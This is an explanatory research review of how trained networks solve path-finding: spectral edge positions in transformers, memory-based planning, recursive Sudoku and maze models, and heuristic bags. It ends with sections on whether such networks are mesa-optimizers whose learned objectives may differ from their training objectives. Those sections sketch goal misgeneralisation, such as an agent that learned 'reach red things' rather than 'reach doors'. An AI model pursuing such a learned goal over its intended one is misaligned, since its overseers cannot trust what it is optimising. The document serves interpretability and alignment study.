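In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 vertices. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, while one-layer networks couldn't learn the task. The researchers found no evidence of Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford or the layer-by-layer climbing that Brinkmann and colleagues described. They propose that the network gives every edge a position in space, with connected edges close together, and then repeatedly takes the edge closest to the goal.

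The positions resemble those mathematicians calculate from a **line graph**, which has a vertex for every edge of the original graph and links two vertices if their edges share an endpoint. In the six-junction maze, the five corridors become five vertices in a row: C-A, A-S, S-B, B-D and D-G.

The **graph Laplacian** L is a table with a row and a column for each vertex. It has the vertex's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 where two vertices are neighbours, and 0 elsewhere. If each vertex v carries a number xᵥ, then

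xᵀLx = Σ (xᵤ − xᵥ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. The total is small when neighbours carry similar numbers. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that L merely multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The set of eigenvalues is the graph's spectrum. If the squares of the numbers in an eigenvector add up to 1, the total above equals its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change gradually across the graph. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and gives every vertex the same number, which is no help in navigation. The eigenvector for the next one, the Fiedler vector, spreads the vertices along a line while keeping neighbours close. For the maze's corridors, it is:

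| C-A | A-S | S-B | B-D | D-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a program, Spectral Line Navigation (SLN). After calculating the positions from one or more eigenvectors, it repeats three steps:

1. Collect the edges at the current vertex and the edges at the goal.
2. Measure the distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
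3. Follow the current vertex's edge from the closest pair.

Corridor A-S is 0.97 away from D-G and S-B is 0.60 away, so from S the program goes to B. It then follows B-D and D-G to the goal.

SLN found shortest paths in 99.32% of test cases, but this figure overstates how well it works. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for about 80% of graphs. For each of the others, Cohen and colleagues added eigenvectors until SLN succeeded, which apparently required knowing the answer. The number of eigenvectors matters even on the maze. With two, A-S is 1.20 from D-G and S-B is 1.29, so SLN goes to A, which is the wrong way. Breadth-first search can't make this mistake because it counts edges instead of estimating distances.

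The network's errors are consistent with this kind of estimate. They tend to occur when many paths are only slightly longer than the shortest, for example when the shortest has four vertices and several others have five. But many approximate methods would do poorly on such graphs, and SLN and the network could have similar overall accuracy without failing on the same graphs.

The network's internals provide better evidence. After the first layer, the distances between the network's representations of edges closely matched those between positions derived from a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for how many neighbours each vertex has. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93 for networks with one, two or four attention heads, and 0.83 with eight. In the second layer, some heads attended to edges at the current vertex and others to edges at the goal,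 as SLN requires.

The researchers also predicted that a network representing the full Laplacian of the line graph would need a hidden state with more than 45 numbers, because graphs of ten vertices can have 45 edges. Networks with 64 numbers learned the task and those with 32 didn't, although 32 were enough when the graphs had at most 25 edges. This is a good test of whether the network needs room for every edge, but any method that gives each edge its own direction would pass it.

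The mismatch with step-by-step search therefore looks like a real finding, but the evidence for the spectral explanation is weaker. On graphs this small, positions based on the number of steps between edges would also correlate with spectral positions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing pairs of edges that are the same number of steps apart. In the maze, C-A and A-S share a junction, as do A-S and S-B, but the first pair differs by 0.23 on the Fiedler vector and the second by 0.37.

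Path merging is another learned procedure with no textbook counterpart. Ye and colleagues' limit for two layers is 9 edges, the greatest possible distance in a graph of ten vertices. However, their method only decides whether two vertices are connected and would need a further step to choose an edge. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) traced a decision in a five-layer shortest-path transformer and found that its middle layers progressively merged neighbouring vertices. They contrast this with human reasoning about graphs, but it sounds much like path merging.

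### Answers stored in memories

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a three-layer transformer that learns a new environment without changing its weights. Its input is a record of another agent's exploration, in which each entry gives a state, an action, the next state and any reward. The last entry is a query giving the agent's current state, and the network must output the best action. They trained it on many environments with the correct actions supplied. Each test environment represents its states by new random vectors, so the network can't recognise them from training.

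One task was an open 5×5 grid with a reward in an unknown place. The other was a maze shaped like a binary tree, where the agent could stay, go up to the parent or go down to either child. The test maze had seven levels and 127 states.

On the grid, the network performed close to its best after the reward had appeared just once in the record. Q-learning, a standard method that learns a score for each action from experience, did worse on the same records.

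Fang and Rajan tested for the learned values typical of model-free reinforcement learning and for model-based planning, which uses a transition model:

- **Values.** A linear probe could read a value for the current state on the grid, but it worked better when the value was based on straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. In the tree, it was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too few to guide the agent through the maze.
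- **Planning.** A planner that works out a route when asked for an action should consult the states along the way. But the memories that influenced the network's choice were mostly near the current state or the goal. The network also still chose correctly when the researchers stopped the query from attending to memories of states in between.

Fang and Rajan propose that, on the grid, the network uses the record to work out each state's coordinates, calculates the angle from the current cell to the goal, and moves in that direction. Probes could decode both the position and the angle by the second layer. Blocking attention to memories near the current cell or the goal did the most damage in that layer, where the network would need to compare the two positions.

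In the tree, the proposed procedure relies on work done before the query:

1. The memories exchange information, working backward from the goal to the root, and mark those that lie on the path between the two.
2. The query looks for a marked memory that contains the current state.
3. If there is one, the network reads the correct child from it. Otherwise, it goes to the parent.

Suppose the six-junction maze is a tree with S at the root and G as the goal. The network marks the memories of S→B, B→D and D→G. An agent at C finds no marked memory, so it moves up to its parent, A, and then to S, where it follows the marked memory to B. In the large test maze, only six states require a move to a child, so moving to the parent is nearly always right.

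Interventions support the last two steps. The network could choose correctly when the query in the final layer attended only to memories of the current state, but its choices got worse when the query could attend only to unmarked ones. Probes also detected marks near the goal earlier than marks at intermediate distances, as expected if the marks spread from the goal. They detected marks far from the goal early too, but this doesn't require a second search, because memories more than six steps from the goal can't be on the path from the root.

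For the tree, no algorithm matched partly because the list omitted backward chaining, which works from the goal up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer also uses backward chaining, but the network here seems to do it in the memories and store the result. Fang and Rajan's planning test would miss this because it examines what the query accesses after the work is done. It would also miss value iteration that had already filled in its table. They looked for values at the query, so testing the memories for values would be a useful addition.

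The grid result is more clearly a finding. The network took shortcuts in over 60% of test runs, often through cells that weren't in the record, which a search limited to remembered steps couldn't do. A search on a map stored in the weights could, since every grid had the same layout, but it wouldn't explain why the network represents the angle to the goal. Following that angle works only because the grid is open, since with a wall in the way, the direction of the goal could be the wrong direction to move.

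### Repeated refinement in hierarchical and tiny recursive models

The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), the larger network in Hoover and colleagues' maze comparison, keeps two hidden states. It updates the low-level state several times, then the high-level state once, and repeats this cycle. The network runs up to 16 groups of cycles, called segments, each of which can produce a complete answer. The tiny recursive model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters and uses one module for both kinds of update. Both train on hard Sudoku puzzles and 30×30 mazes.

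The theory behind HRM's training assumes that once the network has the right answer, its hidden state reaches a **fixed point**, where another segment leaves it unchanged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that this assumption often fails on easy puzzles. HRM solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes failed when only one cell was blank. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this problem.

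On hard puzzles, the error usually stayed flat for many segments and then suddenly fell to zero. In some failures, the hidden state settled at a false fixed point, where the answer stopped changing but was wrong. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses a fixed point instead of gradually working towards the answer. They gave it more guesses by relabelling the digits in nine ways and combining the answers, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A solver that systematically applied the rules would depend less on how the digits are labelled.

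To explain the false fixed points, the researchers counted conflicts in the network's answers:

E = Σ max(0, count(d, u) − 1),

where the sum runs over every digit d and every row, column and box u. A row with two 5s adds 1 to E, for example, and a correct grid has E = 0. In the case they plotted, E had a shallow low point at the false fixed point and rose slightly before falling to 0 at the true one. This resembles a textbook method called local search, which repeatedly changes a complete but faulty answer to reduce its conflicts and can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM minimises E. They didn't run a local search beside the network to see whether the two get stuck on the same grids.

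Two later studies question whether such states are traps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of 16. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures in each version were unfinished computations. On puzzles that remained unsolved, the hidden states typically kept changing rather than settling at a false fixed point.

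In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose that nearly correct answers are saddle points, which attract the hidden state from some directions and let it escape in others. In Sudoku, these answers have repeated digits, and in mazes they correspond to dead ends. A tiny change in the starting state can determine whether the network moves past a saddle or stays near it for a long time. When they trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of equations, wrong answers were stable fixed points early in training and later became saddles.

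The two accounts may be compatible. A saddle that the network leaves after 60 steps looks like a trap if the experiment ends at 16. Ren and Liu also mapped the attraction of a false fixed point on a two-dimensional slice of the hidden state, which could easily miss an escape route in another direction. But HRM and TRM may also differ. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), a study of a randomised TRM, reports results consistent with false fixed points. The choice of checkpoint could matter too. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), TRM averaged 88.3% on the hard Sudokus at its best checkpoint but 77.3% at the end of training.

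Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, disagree with the guessing account in another way, describing HRM as refining a solution step by step while taking the puzzle's constraints into account. In Sudoku, freezing the high-level state after the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, and freezing it later did less harm. This supports gradual progress on average, but average error would also fall smoothly if 16 puzzles each jumped from wrong to right at a different step. Ren and Liu found that error did fall smoothly on average while individual puzzles jumped.

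The evidence that HRM uses the constraints is also weak. Probes could detect rule violations with about 88% accuracy, but deleting the directions they used had no more effect than deleting random ones. Swapping whole hidden states between puzzles had much larger effects. In mazes, copying the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step on. Copying the high-level state had little effect until the final output.

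Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured which cells affect which by adding noise to the hidden state at one cell and recording where the state changed. In TRM's high-level updates on mazes, 58% of the change stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. When the effect passed between high-level cycles, only 3.9% stayed that close. The high-level state seems to make local changes that spread as the network repeats its updates, rather than simply holding a global plan, although the low share between cycles can also mean that the signal has become too diluted to measure well.

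Value iteration and dead-end filling also produce local changes that spread, and none of these measurements distinguishes between them. A comparison would have to start early, because Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's maze solutions largely stabilise after the first high-level update. It would also have to accept any valid path, since Krishna and colleagues found that many of TRM's supposed maze errors were valid paths that differed from the reference answer. These models lack a known match mainly because such comparisons are missing. The studies describe how the hidden state moves, but many different algorithms could produce a fixed point or a saddle.

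### Many narrow rules instead of one procedure

A network might also fail to match any known algorithm because it combines many rules that each work on a limited range of inputs. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) describe such a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of how language models do simple arithmetic. They located the part of the model that does the arithmetic and examined its neurons. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. Together, without acting in a set order, these neurons explained most of the model's accuracy.

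For 27 + 64, one rule might favour answers from 85 to 94 and another might favour answers ending in 1. Only 91 satisfies both, so the model can give the right answer without adding the digits and carrying a one. An interchange intervention on the carry would then fail because no part of the network stores it.

A maze network could similarly combine a preference for corridors that lead towards the goal with a rule against entering short dead ends. Researchers would find no frontier or table of values in it, and comparing it with a better list of search algorithms wouldn't help. The tree-maze transformer already uses one such rule, going to the parent by default, although the marked memories show that it does more than this. HRM's failures on nearly complete Sudokus also suggest rules fitted to the hard puzzles in its training data, but an unstable general procedure could cause the same failures.

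Deleting parts of a network can test whether it uses a bag of heuristics, or many small rules, if the experimenter checks which inputs each deletion affects. Rodrigues and Kang deleted 50 highly active features from HRM, which lowered cell accuracy on Sudoku by 3.6 points, while deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. Either many small rules or one procedure spread across many features could produce this result. Average accuracy can't distinguish between them because deleting a rule that only a few puzzles need barely changes the average. For path-finding, an experimenter would need to sort the mazes by properties such as loops, dead ends and the direction of the goal, then test whether each deletion harms only the mazes where the supposed rule applies.

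## What makes an unnamed procedure a search

We don't need a definition of search to say that a network running breadth-first search is searching. The Sokoban network is harder to classify because it doesn't closely match any named algorithm. Whether it searches depends on what counts as a search, and researchers who look for search inside networks disagree on that.

### Three definitions

The best-known definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. It introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer produced by training, whose objective may differ from the one it was trained on.

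This definition is about a system's structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives a looser account. Familiar algorithms such as A* and Monte Carlo tree search generate candidates, evaluate them and refine the results, but people often search differently. A chess player may look for threats, since each threat rules out every plan that ignores it. Someone who looked only for candidate plans in the player's head would miss this search, because a threat isn't a plan. On this account, all these examples are searches because they shrink a large space of possibilities to one that meets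 some criterion.

Shrinking alone is too weak a requirement, as the same essay points out. An image classifier reduces a huge range of images to one label, and that doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people. For general-purpose search, NicholasKees and janus therefore also require the target to be an input that can change. In A*, for example, one can enter a different goal and the same program will look for it.

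A third approach is to check whether the procedure has the parts of a search. Taufeeque and colleagues list four: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to expand, and a value function for choosing between plans. A slightly simpler version requires candidates, a transition model, an evaluation, and a choice that depends on the evaluation.

A parts test can easily become too specific. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has an eight-item checklist for planning in game-playing agents that closely follows what Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban. An ordinary A* program would fail two of the items: that plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and that a probe can read them from the layers of a ConvLSTM.

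### Four hard cases

| Case | Candidates scored by an explicit objective | Possibilities shrunk to one | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of solved mazes | No | No | No |
| Greedy walk down a stored distance map | One move at a time | Hardly, as the map has already done the work | Yes, one move at a time |
| Dead-end filling | No | Yes | No, it evaluates no routes |
| Competing path segments | Only if activation strength is an objective | Yes | Only if activation strength is an evaluation |

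**The lookup table** is easy to rule out as a search because any searching happened before the table existed, even though it gives the same answers as breadth-first search on every maze it contains. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which learns each output separately can never be a mesa-optimizer.

They also give a toy model of when training should produce a searcher instead. Suppose training can spend P units of effort on N kinds of maze, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend some of that effort, f(x), on a network that does x units of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the N solutions. The best x maximises

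(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 kinds of maze, the best x is 5, and search raises the total per maze from 1,000 to 1,002.5, a gain of only 0.25%. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, and search raises the total from 100 to 125, a gain of 25%. This is one reason to expect search in networks trained on many different mazes, although the model leaves out a lot.

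**The greedy walk** is harder to classify. On the six-junction maze, C – A – S – B – D – G, the stored distances to G are 4 at A and 2 at B. A walker at S compares the numbers at both neighbours and goes to B. It passes the parts test because it has candidate moves, identifies where each move leads, evaluates the results and chooses accordingly. But if the goal moves to C, the walker still goes to B, because the stored distances are still distances to G.

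I would be reluctant to call walking through a maze with a ready-made map a search. But if an earlier layer of the same network worked out the map for this particular maze, then making the map and following it together amount to value iteration, and I would call the whole procedure a search. A researcher therefore has to decide where the procedure begins before applying any definition of search.

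Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which can try out candidates and find out how good they are, from control processes, such as thermostats, which just keep acting on their situation. Demski notes that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control. The walker is close to a controller because it never considers a whole route.

**Dead-end filling** never examines a whole route either, so it fails the parts test. But it can change its target. When the goal moves to C, it closes G, D and B, leaving the correct route, S-A-C. The greedy walk passes the parts test but can't change its target.

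*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* inferred this procedure from one network's output images. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that such a narrow range of goals makes it a poor model for more capable mesa-optimizers. The procedure doesn't seem to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because nothing in it scores a route.

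Like dead-end filling, breadth-first search doesn't compare routes; it returns the first one that reaches the goal. But it does test possible answers, by checking whether a path ends at the goal, while dead-end filling tests only single junctions. This difference is real but small, and it can depend on the implementation. Hoover and colleagues' 18-parameter model also fills dead ends, but it does so by switching cells whenever that lowers the energy of the whole board. That is a local search through candidate boards with an explicit score, so one system can meet the definition of search while another that closes the same cells does not.

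The Sokoban network has competing path segments: several partial routes exist side by side, and the stronger ones suppress the weaker ones until one survives. This procedure counts as a search only if a route's strength represents an evaluation of how good the route is. The mesa-optimizer claim hinges on the same condition.

The definitions differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Hubinger and colleagues want to know whether a network has a goal of its own, so their definition requires an objective. NicholasKees and janus are more worried about overlooking an unfamiliar kind of search. A parts test is for people who need something they can check in the weights.

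### Is looking for search a confused project?

Some alignment researchers now doubt that these disagreements can be settled, or that settling them would help much. Their argument has four premises.

1. **Search algorithms have too little in common.** Binary search starts with all the options and discards half at a time. Gradient descent keeps one option and adjusts it. Other methods generate random options and keep the best.
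2. **No definition is both complete and useful.** One that covers all these methods says little more than that a process starts with some options, turns them into others and ends with a choice. A narrower one may miss whatever a network really does.
3. **Networks can only approximate search.** A network with a fixed number of layers can't run a procedure of unlimited length, so it has to piece one together from heuristics. There is then no sharp line between a search and a pile of heuristics.
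4. **Finding a search may not reveal a goal.** Many kinds of search have no single, consistent objective that a researcher could read or replace.

The conclusion is that researchers should look for smaller steps, such as generating, eliminating or comparing options, rather than for search as a whole.

The first premise is true, but a researcher studying one maze network doesn't need a definition that also covers gradient descent. The second premise matters more for negative results. NicholasKees and janus similarly warn that if a linear probe finds no candidates, the network may still store them in a form the probe can't read. Researchers can get positive results before they settle on a definition. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels and read kernels, and could have described what they found without using the word "search".

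The third premise proves less than it seems to. A breadth-first search that stops early is still a breadth-first search, and its failures are predictable because it misses the more distant goals. A collection of heuristics would fail less predictably. Recurrent networks and models that write out their steps are also not bound by the fixed limit. In practice, though, the line between search and heuristics is blurred. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* defines search as explicitly considering future steps before choosing the next one, and heuristics as learned shortcuts, but acknowledges that some of its hypotheses fall between the two.

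I find the fourth premise the hardest to answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) supports a version of it for language models. Larger models in the one family it studied planned more, but they didn't use the same circuit for every planning task. Planning seemed to emerge task by task, starting with common ones. Such a model may have no single search, and so no single place to look for its goal. But a procedure can be worth understanding even without a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues made their network solve larger levels by strengthening a few kernels, without needing to know its objective.

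The proposed alternative, looking for smaller steps, is probably easier than looking for a complete search, but the conceptual difficulty remains because the steps are ambiguous too. When dead-end filling closes C, one could equally say that it eliminates every route through C or that it modifies a single map. Similarly, merging two options into one is hard to distinguish from changing one and deleting the other.

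### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

In the discussion section of their 2026 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, though the abstract doesn't mention mesa-optimizers. The word "agentic" distinguishes their network from transformers that fit a regression to the examples in their prompt, which other researchers had already called mesa-optimizers.

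The team had made the same claim before, with much less evidence. *Pacing Outside the Box*, its 2024 post, called the network a mesa-optimizer mostly because it solved more levels when given extra time to think. On levels that it could solve only with six thinking steps, adding those steps made it take much longer over the first three boxes, as if it had given up a greedy opening for a better plan. A reader asked whether the network used the extra time to search or just to analyze the current position more elaborately, as a deeper network would. The post's evidence couldn't settle this. The later work on the kernels largely does, since it shows routes growing, failing and being replaced from tick to tick.

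This planning process is one of the two supports the claim now has, and the evidence for it is now stronger. An automatic labelling method found path channels in four more independently trained networks. These networks also had the extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions.

The other evidence for search is what the researchers call a learned value function. The strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though training penalised every step. They present this as a harmless case of a learned objective differing from the training objective.

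A less exciting explanation is that route strength isn't an objective. In the experiment with two prepared routes, the network switched from the longer to the shorter when the researchers left one more square of the longer route unfinished. The finished routes were the same both times, yet their ranking reversed. An objective should rank two finished plans the same way regardless of how the search reached them. Route strength behaves more like a record of how the search is going. The researchers roughly interpret the result as the network valuing plans that are close to completion, but that is a rule for deciding which plan to finish and doesn't specify what the plans are for.

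Taufeeque and colleagues define search in their slides as considering many plans and picking the best one according to some criterion. The network meets the first half fairly well. To accept that it meets the second half, a stricter reader would want to see that changing the criterion changes the plans.

Moving a target only inside the hidden state would be a better test than moving it in the picture of the level. Plans already follow the targets, which are in different places in every level, but a network with a fixed rule for drawing routes back from red squares would produce the same result. In the better test, the experimenter would erase the mark for one target, write it at an empty square, and block the encoder from restoring the original at the next tick. If the routes then ended at the new square and the player pushed a box there, the network would have a target that researchers can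 find and edit. Taufeeque and colleagues have changed planned moves, wall signals and kernels in this way, but they don't report doing it with targets.

Even this would change only the goal's location and leave what counts as a goal the same. To test that, an experimenter could add a new kind of square to the level and rewire the encoder so that the new squares start backward routes and the old targets don't. If that one change redirected the whole plan and the rest of the network worked as before, we could fairly say that the rewired weights store the objective. If the player still tended to move towards the old targets, the preference for them would have to be spread over many parts of the network, which is hard to reconcile with an explicitly represented objective.

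Hubinger and colleagues explain why the distinction matters with the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Knowing how it plans its route wouldn't reveal which goal it learned. For the Sokoban network, I think there is strong evidence of planning but only weak evidence of an objective, so it is a reasonable hypothesis, rather than a finding, that the network is a "mesa-optimizer".

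### Degrees of match

Some of the argument over the word "search" could be avoided by stating how closely a network matches a particular algorithm. Four degrees seem enough:

- **Same steps.** He and colleagues' ten-connection circuit updates distances in the same rounds as Bellman-Ford.
- **Same stored quantities in another order.** Path merging stores reachable sets, as breadth-first search does, but extends them by doubling and from every vertex at once.
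- **Same parts assembled differently.** The Sokoban network has partial routes, something like a transition model and a way to choose, but no textbook combines them as it does.
- **Same outputs only.** Cohen and colleagues' transformer nearly always finds a shortest path, as breadth-first search would, but apparently does so from the positions of edges in space.

The degree of match between a network and an algorithm doesn't depend on how much anyone has proved about the network. DT-Net may well take the same steps as dead-end filling, but most of the evidence so far is about its outputs. The degree does depend on which algorithm is chosen for comparison. A lookup table of shortest routes matches breadth-first search only in its outputs, but it matches a route-lookup program step for step.

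A network that follows the same steps as a known algorithm has that algorithm's guarantees and known failures, at least on inputs where the match holds. A network that computes the same quantities in another order may need far fewer rounds, but a researcher still knows what to look for in the hidden state. If only the parts are the same, researchers can no longer predict the network's behavior from the textbook algorithm and have to work it out from how the parts are connected. If only the outputs agree, they could differ on the next unfamiliar maze.
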